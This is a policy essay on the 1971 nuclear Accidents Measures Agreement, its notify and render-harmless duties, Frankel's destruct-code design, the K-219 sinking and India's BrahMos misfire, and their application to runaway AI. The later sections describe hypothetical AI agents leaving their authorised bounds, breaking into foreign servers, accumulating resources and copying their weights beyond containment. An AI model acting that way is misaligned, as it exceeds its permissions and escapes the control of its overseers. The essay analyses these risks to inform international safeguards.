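# Duties to notify and render harmless after an accidental nuclear launch, applied to runaway AI systems

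## What the 1971 agreement requires after an accidental launch

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, also called the Accidents Measures Agreement, in Washington on 30 September 1971, and it took effect the same day. According to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's published copy of the text, both powers wanted the agreement because a technical fault, a human failure, a misread incident or an unauthorised act could set off a nuclear war even with elaborate precautions.

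Article 2 of the 1971 agreement imposes two duties after an incident. Each state must notify the other immediately, and the state whose weapon is involved must make every effort to render it harmless before it causes damage.

Governments can face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. An AI system built by a company in one country could break into computers abroad without anyone ordering it to, and a rival government could mistake the intrusion for an attack. Whether the 1971 duties to notify and render harmless would help in that case, and whether any state could carry them out, depends first on what Article 2 requires.

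### The trigger and the duty to notify

Under Article 2, the same three conditions trigger both the duty to notify and the duty to render harmless. There must be an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained" incident, it must involve a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon, and it must be one that could create a risk of nuclear war.

The article covers a wide range of causes. A missile that fires because of an electrical fault is an accident, and an officer who launches without orders commits an unauthorised act. The article also covers unexplained incidents, so a state cannot delay its warning until its engineers have found the cause. This matters most in the first minutes, when the state knows that something is wrong but not why. The article does not cover a launch that a government orders deliberately. It does not contain the word "launch", so it could also apply to a stolen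 warhead or a bomb that drops from an aircraft.

The words "possible" and "could" mean that the duty applies even when neither the detonation nor the war is certain. But the agreement does not specify who judges whether a risk of war exists, so in practice each state decides for itself. A government embarrassed by a bomb that had fallen on its own farmland might reason that no foreign power would mistake this for an attack and keep quiet, and nothing in the text clearly forbids that reasoning.

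Article 2 requires the parties to notify "each other", so the duty falls on both sides, whoever owns the weapon. A state that detected signs of trouble with the other side's missile would owe a warning just as the owner would. The parties must give notice "immediately", but the article sets no limit in minutes. It also does not list what a warning must contain, so a message that gave no cause, location or likely point of impact would still count as a notification.

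Article 2 does not oblige either side to build the means to detect an incident, although a state can report only what it has noticed. This was probably a small omission for nuclear weapons, because armed forces guard and count their own warheads.

### The duty to render harmless

The second duty falls only on "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved". The article does not require the other state to help or give it a right to send its own people.

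The owner must immediately "make every effort to take necessary measures" to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon. It may either disarm the warhead and leave it in one piece or blow it up. It must do this without the weapon "causing damage", and since the article does not say to whom, harm to a third country or to the owner's own territory also counts. The drafters did not specify a method, and neither state equipped its nuclear missiles with post-launch destruct, a means of destroying or disarming a missile by remote command.

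The duty to render harmless is what lawyers call an obligation of conduct, a duty to make the required effort rather than to achieve a result. A surgeon, for example, must provide competent care but does not have to cure the patient, whereas a borrower must repay a loan even if he has tried hard to find the money and failed. Article 2 says that the owner will "make every effort" to render the weapon harmless. If the owner tries everything available and the warhead still explodes, the explosion alone does not put the owner in breach. But an owner that had a way to stop the weapon and did not use it would be in breach, even if the warhead turned out to be a dud.

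On the more natural reading, the agreement allows a state to keep missiles that it cannot recall, provided that after an accident it does whatever remains possible. The duty to make "every effort" begins "in the event of such an incident", so it governs what the owner does once the incident has started. Preparation comes under Article 1, in which each side promises to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary", which leaves the choice of safeguards to each government. One could argue instead that a serious promise to make every effort includes preparing the means of stopping a weapon beforehand.

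Article 2 does not qualify the duty to notify with "every effort"; the state must send the warning at once. This makes a breach easier to establish afterwards. To show that a state had failed to make every effort, its rival would need to know what options the weapon's owner had and which of them it tried, and the owner holds most of that evidence.

Summaries of the agreement tend to omit the second duty, to render the weapon harmless. The summary that the Federation of American Scientists publishes, for example, lists only three main areas: safeguards against accidents, immediate notification, and advance notice of missile launches in the other side's direction. The two governments' follow-up instruments of 1976 and 1987 both dealt with messages and added nothing about how to stop a weapon.

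### The hotline, the message codes and the agreement's present status

Article 6 requires the two governments to send urgent notices primarily over the Direct Communications Link, the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In the 1970s the hotline carried written messages over teletype circuits. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret memorandum for the White House, describes the American procedure. The president had to approve every outgoing message, and a senior officer at the Pentagon then had to confirm with the White House that the text he had received was authentic. An urgent message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Messages from Moscow arrived in Russian and had typically taken about ten minutes to translate. If the Soviet side needed as long to translate an American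 message, transmission and translation together took about 15 minutes, or half the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

A later protocol did fix the message formats. The two sides signed it in Geneva on 30 September 1976, and it took effect on 30 March 1977. In place of a freshly written text, the sender transmits a code word and a number, and each side already holds the full message that belongs to each code. This shortened transmission and presumably spared the translators as well. The protocol covers six situations:

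- an incident that meets the trigger of Article 2, in nearly the same words, with details to follow;
- unidentified objects that missile warning systems have detected (ATOM 222);
- interference with those systems or with related communications (ATOM 333);
- a failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, which has strayed or may stray beyond national territory (ATOM 444);
- a request that the other side explain a nuclear incident (ATOM 555);
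- an explanation that a state volunteers so that the other side will not misread its actions (ATOM 666).

The code for stray missiles covers launches that Article 2 does not, such as that of a test rocket with no warhead. Such a rocket is not a nuclear weapon, but it may look just like an armed one on a rival's radar. The protocol leaves the sender to decide whether such a notice is warranted. The receiver of any of the six messages must immediately take all actions within its power, in line with the agreement, to reduce the risk of war.

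The protocol's wording stayed classified for decades, but its existence was public by November 1979. That month, the Senate published testimony in which Robert Buchheim, an American arms-control official, named the protocol and gave its date of entry into force (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), which announced the protocol's first publication, nevertheless suggests that it may have been entirely secret until a presidential library released it in 2013.

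Buchheim was the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that handled disagreements about the agreement. Article 7 commits the two sides to consult on how they carry out its terms, and in December 1972 they gave that work to the commission, which consisted of an American and a Soviet team. Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The agreement provides for no inspectors, court or penalty. A state that suspected its rival of hiding an accident, or of making less than every effort, could only ask about it in private consultations and judge the answer for itself.

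In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices that exchange routine arms-control notices. The agreement that set them up reaffirms the 1971 obligations. But the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* shows that the 1987 protocol assigns the centres only one kind of notice under the 1971 agreement, notice of planned missile launches. Warnings under Article 2 of the 1971 agreement stayed with the hotline.

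The agreement very probably still binds the United States and Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations. Article 8 gives it unlimited duration, the text contains no withdrawal clause, and the 1976 protocol lasts as long as the agreement does. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists it as in force in January 2020. The Russian Foreign Ministry's draft *Treaty between The United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021), which Moscow proposed to Washington that December, reaffirmed both sides' commitments under the 1971 agreement but was not signed. Both documents predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so they are weak evidence of how either state would behave on the hotline now.

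### From a missile to an AI system

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer is the company or institute that trains the model, not the state where it is based. The operator is whoever puts the model to use, and may be neither the developer nor the state. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, often over the internet. It can write and run programs, log in to other machines and send messages without a person approving each step.

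A runaway AI system is one that acts outside the bounds its developer or operator authorised and that nobody has yet stopped. Those bounds cover which machines the system may reach, which accounts it may use and which actions need a person's consent. For example, an agent that an operator tells to look for security holes in a test server stays within its bounds while it attacks that server. It leaves them when it goes on to a stranger's server, even if it does so only because that server holds something useful for the task. The definition requires neither malice nor a plan to escape. It excludes an agent that an intelligence service has ordered to attack a rival, however much damage the agent does, much as Article 2 excludes a missile that a government fires on purpose.

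The causes in Article 2 apply fairly well to runaway AI systems. A badly configured test can release an agent by accident, and the owner of a machine under attack may at first have no explanation for it. The meaning of "unauthorised" changes somewhat, because the actor without authority may be the system itself rather than a person, as it was in 1971.

Article 2's trigger, a possible nuclear detonation, does not carry over to AI. A nuclear explosion is a single, obviously serious event, whereas an AI agent outside its bounds may have done anything from reading a file it should not have read to shutting down a power grid. States that wanted an AI version of Article 2 would have to choose a threshold for notification between those extremes. The United States and China will have to do the same if they want to use the incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 for such warnings.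 For an AI system, the equivalent of rendering a weapon harmless is containment, which means stopping the system, ending its access to other machines and accounting for any copies.

Article 2 also assumes that a missile is one object, belongs to a state, flies for about half an hour and cannot be copied. An AI system may differ on all four points.

When a missile leaves its silo, the owner knows which missile it has to stop and how many have launched. One AI model can run on thousands of machines at once, and each run has its own task and connections. Some runs may be operating outside their limits while the rest do ordinary work for paying customers, so stopping the system may mean finding the few that have gone wrong or switching off all of them.

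The parties to the 1971 agreement can tell at once which of them must act, because the duty falls on the party that owns the weapon. With AI, a company in one country may have trained the model, a customer in a second may have given it the task, and the machines running it may be in a third. The three governments may not own any of these things or even know that the system exists. The exception is a system that a defence ministry runs on its own closed network, where ownership is nearly as clear as it is for a missile.

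An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and sometimes less. In October 1979 a warning system falsely reported a missile from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive recounts that Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered afterwards how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Everyone knows whether a missile has struck once its flight time is over, but an AI incident has no fixed length. An agent can do its damage in seconds, or it can work unnoticed for weeks, which would give its owner far more time to contain it but no obvious moment to start.

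The duty to render harmless applies differently to AI systems than to missiles, mainly because model weights can be copied. Once a missile is destroyed, its owner can say that the danger from it is over. But a runaway system, or a thief who obtains the weights, can put a second copy on another machine. The owner can then make every effort in good faith, shutting down every machine it knows of, and still be unable to tell its rival that the system has stopped.

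## Whether nuclear states could carry out the two duties

Even for missiles, the duty to render harmless has mostly been a formal commitment. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel found it remarkable that the United States, 19 years after accepting this duty, still had no means of carrying it out once a missile was in flight.

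### Why operational missiles carry no destruct mechanism

The equipment already existed. During a missile test, a range safety officer watches the flight and can blow up the missile by radio if it strays. Frankel mentions an officer who destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters by remote command after the shuttle exploded, and another who came within seconds of destroying a Trident II submarine missile on its third test flight.

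Frankel also looked for evidence that anyone in government had studied fitting such a device to nuclear-armed missiles. He searched the archives of the Air Force and of contractors such as RAND and TRW, spoke to programme managers at the Pentagon, and asked former officials who would have known of a study, including the former defence secretaries Harold Brown and Robert McNamara. He found nothing. He could have missed a classified study, but he also found that most arms-control specialists had forgotten the duty or paid little attention to it.

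Gerard Smith, who led the American side in negotiating the 1971 agreement, described an international obligation to make "every feasible effort" to prevent accidents from causing nuclear war, in a 1980 memoir that Frankel quotes. Because of the word "feasible", a government that had not fitted its missiles with receivers for a destruct command would have an excuse.

Strategic Air Command, which ran the U.S. Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to put destruct charges on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes this account from the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents. It also quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of the command, who objected that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would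 allow people with inside knowledge to "dud" the weapon.

Power's objection has some force. An accident would probably involve one missile or a handful, but an enemy with the destruct codes might disable hundreds at once. An enemy who merely believed he could do this might be more willing to attack. Strategic Air Command therefore accepted a small chance of an accident it could not stop to avoid a small chance of losing the whole force. Bombers avoided this choice because they could fly under orders to turn back unless they received a further order to attack. The National Security Archive notes that intercontinental missiles could have no such "positive control".

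The gap remains in the United States. Allen and Levin, a retired Marine Corps general and a technology executive, wrote in September 2024 that Frankel's finding was still true. In early 2025, The Christian Science Monitor's *Deep underground, missileers watch over America’s nuclear weapons* reported from a missile training site in Wyoming that a launched intercontinental missile cannot be recalled. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says the same of nuclear-armed missiles in general in *Nuclear Use Authority*.

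India may be an exception. One copy of the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) mentions in passing that India's nuclear-armed missiles have a self-destruct mechanism. This is weak evidence, because another copy of the article lacks those words and neither copy cites a source for the claim.

### How Frankel's system would work

Frankel set out a five-step system: detect the launch, relay the news, decide whether to abort, send the destruct signal, and inform the countries concerned.

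In 1990 the United States had only a partial ability to detect its own launches early. For land-based missiles, Frankel proposed radar near the missile fields, sensors beside the silos or special circuits in the launch control centres. Early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of rocket exhaust, were already positioned to cover American launches as well as Soviet ones. They could also detect missiles launched from submarines, as could radar on other ships. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for this, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch by satellite. Cruise missiles of that period took hours to arrive, so the transmitter could delay the signal until it would no longer reveal the launching ship's position.

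The news then goes to a control centre, where someone must decide whether to destroy the missile. Only the people who may order a launch can say that a launch was unauthorised, so in the United States the president and those who act with his authority would also have to hold the power to destroy. A president who delegated launch authority during a crisis would have to delegate the authority to destroy to the same level. Lower down, Frankel wanted different people to handle launching and destroying, presumably so that a crew that fired without orders could not also stop the missile from being destroyed.

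He estimated that an intercontinental missile's flight gives leaders about 20 minutes to make this decision, which is generous. Frankel preferred to destroy the warhead near the top of its arc, which it reaches about halfway through a half-hour flight. That would leave a president at most 15 minutes, minus the time for detection and transmission. A submarine-launched missile takes about half as long to arrive. Allen and Levin add that when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, a layer of hot, electrically charged gas forms around it and blocks radio signals until only a few seconds of flight remain.

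To destroy the missile, the control centre sends a code, which travels by satellite because the missile is soon beyond the horizon. The code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros that matches a string stored in the missile. Frankel calculated how strong the satellite's transmitter would have to be, and deliberately chose unfavourable conditions. His satellite sits in geostationary orbit, 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth, and the missile's antenna listens equally in all directions, so nobody has to point it. The calculation runs as follows:

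- **Data rate.** The satellite sends 50 different codes of 32 bits, six times each, or 9,600 bits. Frankel allows ten minutes for this but leaves the channel silent for most of that time, so the bits must fit into 60 seconds. That makes 160 bits per second and calls for a receiver bandwidth of about 160 hertz.
- **Noise.** A receiver at room temperature (300 kelvin) produces noise of its own, equal to Boltzmann's constant times temperature times bandwidth: 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 160 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts.
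- **Signal needed.** Engineers usually consider a signal ten times as strong as the noise adequate. Frankel asks for a hundred times, or 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, to cover losses.
- **Antennas.** At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a 40-centimetre dish on the satellite covers the whole visible face of the Earth and makes the signal 158 times stronger than if it spread in every direction. The missile's antenna collects whatever falls on about 8 × 10⁻⁴ square metres.
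- **Distance.** By the time the signal arrives, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π × (4.2 × 10⁷ metres)², about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ square metres.

The power required is the signal needed, times the area of the sphere, divided by the dish's gain and the collecting area:

(6.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 2.2 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (158 × 8 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 12 watts

An LED light bulb draws about as much power. A satellite 2,000 kilometres above the ground would need only one twenty-fifth of that. The expense comes from launching the satellites and redesigning the re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry the warheads, to hold an antenna and a receiver.

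The last step is to tell the target country. Frankel wanted a hotline-style connection in the control centre, where the people who aborted the missile could pass on its exact position, time and trajectory, so the target country would know where to look. In his design, the duty to notify and the duty to render harmless depend on each other, because the target country has to see that the weapon is gone.

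### Why the rival must see the warhead destroyed

The easiest way to render a missile harmless would be to disarm it by radio and let it fall. Nobody would die in a nuclear explosion, and on a literal reading the owner would have largely satisfied Article 2. Frankel nevertheless held that disarming could not be the only option. A disarmed warhead follows the same path as a live one and looks the same on radar. A rival that plans to launch its own missiles before incoming ones land would have to decide whether to launch while the disarmed warhead was still in flight, with only the owner's word that it was disarmed.

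The best time to disable the missile would be the first few minutes of flight, while its engines still burn. The charges that testers already use would be enough, and the missile would not yet have appeared on the rival's radar, although the rival's satellites might have detected its heat. But Allen and Levin put this boost phase at about five minutes, and Frankel thought that detecting a launch and confirming that it was unauthorised could easily take longer.

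After that, the owner has to destroy the warhead in space. A conventional charge could blow the re-entry vehicle apart, which radar would show. Frankel saw a flaw in this too, because a dishonest owner could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact and on course. He therefore considered setting off the warhead itself at very low yield. Satellites can detect X-rays, and X-rays from the right spot would prove that the weapon no longer existed. The owner could hold down the yield by making the first stage of the bomb implode badly, or by shutting the valve that feeds it tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. The most convincing proof that a weapon is harmless would thus be a small nuclear explosion in space, during a crisis, above a rival who has just learned of an accidental launch and who would need a good deal of trust to be reassured by it.

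Cruise missiles are easier to divert because they steer themselves throughout their flight. A command could turn one towards an ocean or the North Pole and make it climb to where radar could follow it, while a beacon signalled the change of course.

Allen and Levin propose a radio link that would let the president abort a launched missile, and want the Pentagon to build it into Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III. Depending on the stage of flight, the missile would blow itself up, fly into outer space or disarm its warhead. Disarming would protect the people below, but it would not meet Frankel's condition unless the rival could check that the warhead had been disarmed.

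### The objections and the disable code

The main objection Frankel had to answer was Strategic Air Command's fear that an enemy might guess, intercept or steal the codes.

Guessing is the weakest of these threats. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer could broadcast all of them in seconds, but if the missile accepted only 100 attempts, the chance of a correct guess would be about 2 in 100 million. A 64-bit code would cut the odds by a further factor of about four billion and, by Frankel's formula, would need a transmitter power of only about 24 watts, twice that for 32 bits.

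The codes have to change from time to time, and each new one could be intercepted on its way from the missile to the control centre. Frankel's solution was to scramble the code with a second random number, the key, of which the missile field and the control centre each hold a copy. The missile field compares the code with the key digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, it sends 010011. The control centre compares that with the key in the same way and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper sees only another random number, and because the code contains no words, he learns nothing that would help him with the next one.

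Theft is harder to rule out. A spy at one missile field could steal the codes for only a small part of the force, but higher command posts would hold more codes. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate groups at protected sites, or splitting each code so that a thief would need pieces from several places. He admitted that no such measure eliminates the risk, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear there was no risk.

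The disable code was his answer to Bundy. The destruct mechanism stays switched on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once the president has irrevocably decided to attack, the control centre sends the disable code to switch the mechanism off, either just before the launch order or after the missiles have left. The mechanism cannot be switched on again by radio, so an enemy who had stolen every destruct code could no longer use them. The centre would withhold the disable code after a launch on warning, when leaders fire because they believe that an attack is under way, because they may still need to destroy the missiles.

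This meets most of the Air Force's objection but leaves one gap. Frankel wanted senior commanders to keep the disable codes even when they had delegated the launch codes, so that they could still destroy a missile that a subordinate had fired through a misunderstanding. If a surprise attack killed those commanders, the surviving crews would fire back with missiles that still accepted a destruct code. An enemy that had stolen the codes could then destroy the retaliating missiles. Although this is unlikely, military planners refused destruct charges because of such unlikely scenarios.

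Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that the mechanism would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. He replied partly that they disliked electronic locks even more. These locks stop a crew from arming a weapon without a code from higher command, and the Navy did not use them on its ships in 1990. Given the choice, the commanders showed some preference for a device that acts only after they have fired the weapon and finished their part. Frankel said the control centre would test the circuits regularly, but he did not estimate how often a faulty receiver might destroy a missile that the president had meant to launch.

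Leaders might also take more risks if they could abort a missile after launch. A president could fire at the first sign of an attack and use the flight time to find out whether the attack is real. Frankel recognized that this option makes the threat to launch on warning more believable, which may deter an attacker, but that a leader might also "play chicken" with missiles in the air. He thought such brinkmanship unrealistic given 40 years of nuclear history. That argument is weak because no leader in those years could have called a missile back, which may be a large part of why they were cautious. A rival who saw the missiles coming would also have no reason to wait to see whether they would be aborted.

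A system for destroying nuclear missiles after launch was feasible in 1990 and would be easier to build now. The United States has none because its military thought the risk of an enemy using it was worse than the risk of an accidental launch, and no later government has overruled that judgement.

### K-219: the Soviet submarine off Bermuda

An accident on the Soviet submarine K-219 north of Bermuda tested both duties on 3 October 1986. Fuel leaked into one of the submarine's missile tubes and exploded. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads. The National Security Archive (2016) recounts that the crew put out the fire and had to shut down the reactors by hand, and that one sailor, Sergey Preminin, died shutting them down. According to The National Interest's *Newly Exposed Documents Reveal a Hidden Chapter on the Sunken Russian Submarine*, the explosion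 threw the missile and its warheads into the sea.

Moscow told Washington quickly, though accounts differ on how quickly. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviets informed the Americans immediately, on 3 October. In Bernews' *Kremlin Files Shed New Light On Sub Disaster* (2019), President Reagan learned of an urgent message from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, by telephone at Camp David on 4 October. If the later date is right, Moscow may have taken most of a day, which is fast for a Soviet government but stretches the meaning of "immediately".

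Moscow's message about the fire reached Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS reported it. Moscow said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported at the time. The White House praised the speed of the notice and offered help.

There is no sign that Moscow invoked the 1971 agreement. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the accident on 6 October, a few hours after the submarine sank. The minutes, held in the National Security Archive as *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, do not mention the agreement. Gorbachev proposed to inform the Americans of the sinking "in the same way as we acted last time", together with the International Atomic Energy Agency, allied governments and TASS. This was a plan for handling publicity, with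 the Americans as one audience among several. On Moscow's account of the facts, Article 2 did not apply, because it requires a possible nuclear detonation and the Soviets had ruled one out.

The circumstances also made it easier to be candid. The Chernobyl reactor had exploded that April, and Soviet secrecy about it had done Gorbachev a lot of harm abroad. He was due to meet Reagan in Reykjavik within days, and both men wanted the summit to go well. The damaged boat was on the surface near the American coast, and Gorbachev told his colleagues that the Americans were watching the evacuation. K-219 shows that a nuclear state can give prompt notice of an embarrassing accident, but it is weaker evidence of what a state would do if it had a fair chance of hiding one.

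Even this notice was more reassuring than the facts. Experts had told the leadership that the warheads would corrode on the seabed and release a limited amount of radioactivity, which would not reach the surface. Gorbachev first suggested mentioning possible contamination at great depth, and then a vaguer statement that experts were studying the consequences. By the end of the meeting he wanted the announcement to say there was no threat of nuclear contamination. A rival who received the notice could not have known what the drafts had contained.

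The Soviet navy tried to save the submarine. According to the minutes in the National Security Archive, a commission of naval specialists worked around the clock, and a party went back on board to feel the hull by hand for hot spots because the boat had no sensors to detect them. A Soviet ship took the submarine in tow. On the morning of 6 October the towline broke, and at 11:03 the boat sank in water about 5,500 metres deep. Specialists expected that, at worst, some conventional explosive in the warheads might go off with the force of 40 kilograms of TNT and scatter plutonium. The warheads were harmless to anyone on the surface mainly because they had sunk so deep.

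If the duty had applied, Moscow could have argued that it made every effort. A stricter judge might have asked whether that included accepting the American offer of help. The country best placed to help with an accident may also be the one the owner least wants near its technology. No reply had reached the White House when the press reported the offer, and the Politburo was instead concerned that the Americans, who had once raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific, might try again. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador in Washington, suggested leaving ships at the site to prevent it.

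### The BrahMos missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a missile, very probably a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The 1971 agreement did not apply, because India and Pakistan are not parties to it and, according to Pakistani officials, the missile was "certainly unarmed". The case is still relevant to the two duties, because both states have nuclear weapons and Pakistan could not know what the missile carried as it approached.

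Pakistan published a timeline, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Pakistani radar picked up the missile over India at 18:43:43 local time, flying at more than twice the speed of sound. It crossed the border three minutes later, travelled 124 kilometres inside Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, 6 minutes and 46 seconds after it was detected. It damaged some property and injured nobody. Indian officials later placed the launch some 175 kilometres from where Pakistan had first detected the missile, so it had probably been in the air for a few minutes before Pakistan detected it.

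India could hardly have warned Pakistan before the crash. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight time of a supersonic missile from northern or central India to Pakistani territory at two to five minutes, too short for a hotline call. Frankel's figure of 20 minutes applies to rivals an ocean apart. A call during the following hour would still have helped a great deal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put strike aircraft and frontline bases on high alert, with the bases remaining on alert until 14 March. An analysis by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) mentions reports that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike but held back.

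India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened and one day after Pakistan's military described the missile at a press conference. Pakistani officials said India had not used the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations. Deccan Herald's *A broken arrow raises serious questions* noted that India neither disputed nor explained this. A retired Indian air marshal told The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile* that he believed India had made the call, but the outlet could not confirm it. Unnamed Indian sources also claimed that India had told Pakistan before the press conference. The Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies' *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, a Pakistani reply, pointed out that no official Indian statement mentions such a message, and asked when it was sent and which offices were involved.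 Until India provides these details, the Pakistani version is more likely.

India had also promised to report inadvertent airspace violations. The political scientist Christopher Clary cites a 1991 agreement in *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* (War on the Rocks). The agreement obliges each country to investigate such a violation promptly and to inform the other's air force headquarters of the results "without delay", through diplomatic channels. A separate 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball 2022) compares India's delay with the 2005 agreement, but that agreement's notice requirement was of little use here because BrahMos is a cruise missile and nobody had planned a test.

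It is unclear why India stayed silent. Perhaps it hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the wreckage. It may also not have known where the missile had gone. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament on 15 March that the government had "later learnt" of the landing in Pakistan, but did not say how much later (Rediff, 2022). Yet Kapil Kak, a retired air vice marshal, thought that the head of the air force would have heard about the misfire within five minutes. APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications*, which quotes him, suggests that officials may have wanted to settle the facts among themselves before taking a public position. It also suggests that they could have confirmed the misfire at once in a brief statement.

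India waited for the facts before explaining the launch, but its explanation still changed. Its first statement blamed a "technical malfunction". In August 2022 the air force announced that a court of inquiry had found departures from standard procedure, and it dismissed three officers (Kadidal, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*, 2022). The air force later told a court in Delhi that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box (Editorji, *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*, 2024). The later explanation is probably true, but the Federation of American Scientists noted early on that India had a reason to prefer human error to a fault in the missile, because it had just sold BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million. India would not have risked giving a wrong explanation if it had immediately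 issued the kind of warning the 1971 agreement requires, stating only that a missile had gone astray and that nobody yet knew why.

Sources also disagree about whether India could have destroyed the missile in flight. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could have aborted the flight. Analysts and military officers who spoke to The Wire believed that it could self-destruct, or at least take new instructions in flight, and wondered why the operators had not used this capability. Pakistan's government asked the same question on 12 March in its Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), and demanded a joint investigation. If the mechanism existed, the crew would still have needed a practised procedure for using it, because they would have had only a few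 minutes to realise what had happened, get permission and send the command, during a maintenance inspection when nobody expected a launch.

Pakistan learned that the missile was harmless only after it landed. Media accounts cited by War on the Rocks suggest that Pakistani authorities considered retaliation until they had examined the crash site and found no serious damage. Frankel's condition, that the target must be able to see for itself, was therefore met only after impact, and a nuclear warhead would not have allowed that kind of inspection. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that the Indian government's lawyer later told the Delhi court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war".

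A simpler precaution than Frankel's is to aim missiles by default where they would do little harm if fired by accident. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to aim their long-range missiles at the open ocean by default. In War on the Rocks, Clary suggested that India and Pakistan, whose missiles often cannot reach an ocean, could use empty land such as the Thar desert. A similar default may have helped in 2022, since Indian defence sources said that "certain factors" had kept the missile away from any target in its guidance system. A safe default needs no command after launch, so it does not depend on anyone noticing the launch in time, and it gives an enemy no code to steal. But it protects only against accidents, because an officer who fires without orders can enter a real target first.

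## The case for a duty to report and contain runaway AI

Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund that works on global catastrophic risks, proposed in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) that Washington and Beijing sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement. It would centre on a hotline for incidents involving civilian and military AI systems. The two governments could set up a new line or agree to use the ones they already have, a hotline from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008. The agreement could also require notice of major AI training runs and new military systems that use AI, much as the 1971 agreement requires notice of some missile launches.

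Ruhl writes that prevention needs to be backed by mechanisms to "respond to and contain incidents", but he proposes no clause obliging either government to contain one. When he describes the 1971 agreement, he mentions its rules on communication but leaves out the duty to render a weapon harmless.

He gives two examples of when the hotline would help. In one, an American autonomous military system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the United States tells the Chinese military that the system's actions are unintended. Article 2 of the 1971 agreement would fit this case almost unchanged, because a state owns the system and knows where it is. A duty to render harmless would also require the United States to recall or disable the system.

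In the other example, an AI developer in a third country has trained a system that starts accumulating resources on stock markets and tries to reach critical infrastructure. China learns of this and calls the United States, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together. Neither has authority over the developer. A duty that binds only the owner's state would therefore not require either government to stop the system, and it would bind the third country only if that country had signed.

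### Who argues for containment

Proposals for a hotline are easier to find than ones for a duty to contain runaway AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), for example, recommends regular talks and an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, but no duty to stop a runaway system.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, came somewhat closer. Ruhl quotes their 2024 Beijing statement, in which the scientists warned that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". In Venice later that year, they called on states to agree on emergency preparedness, including tripwires, which are warning signs chosen in advance that call for action if a system shows them. A tripwire commits governments to act as well as talk, but the scientists did not specify which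 government would have to shut down which systems.

International lawyers offer a firmer basis in customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as law. It already requires each state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm to other states. The duty depends on the state knowing of the risk or being in a position to know. According to a Columbia Law School commentary, this no-harm rule creates obligations of conduct in environmental matters, and the test is due diligence, the care one could reasonably expect of that state. In 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the rule to climate change. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the court held that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm as far as possible.

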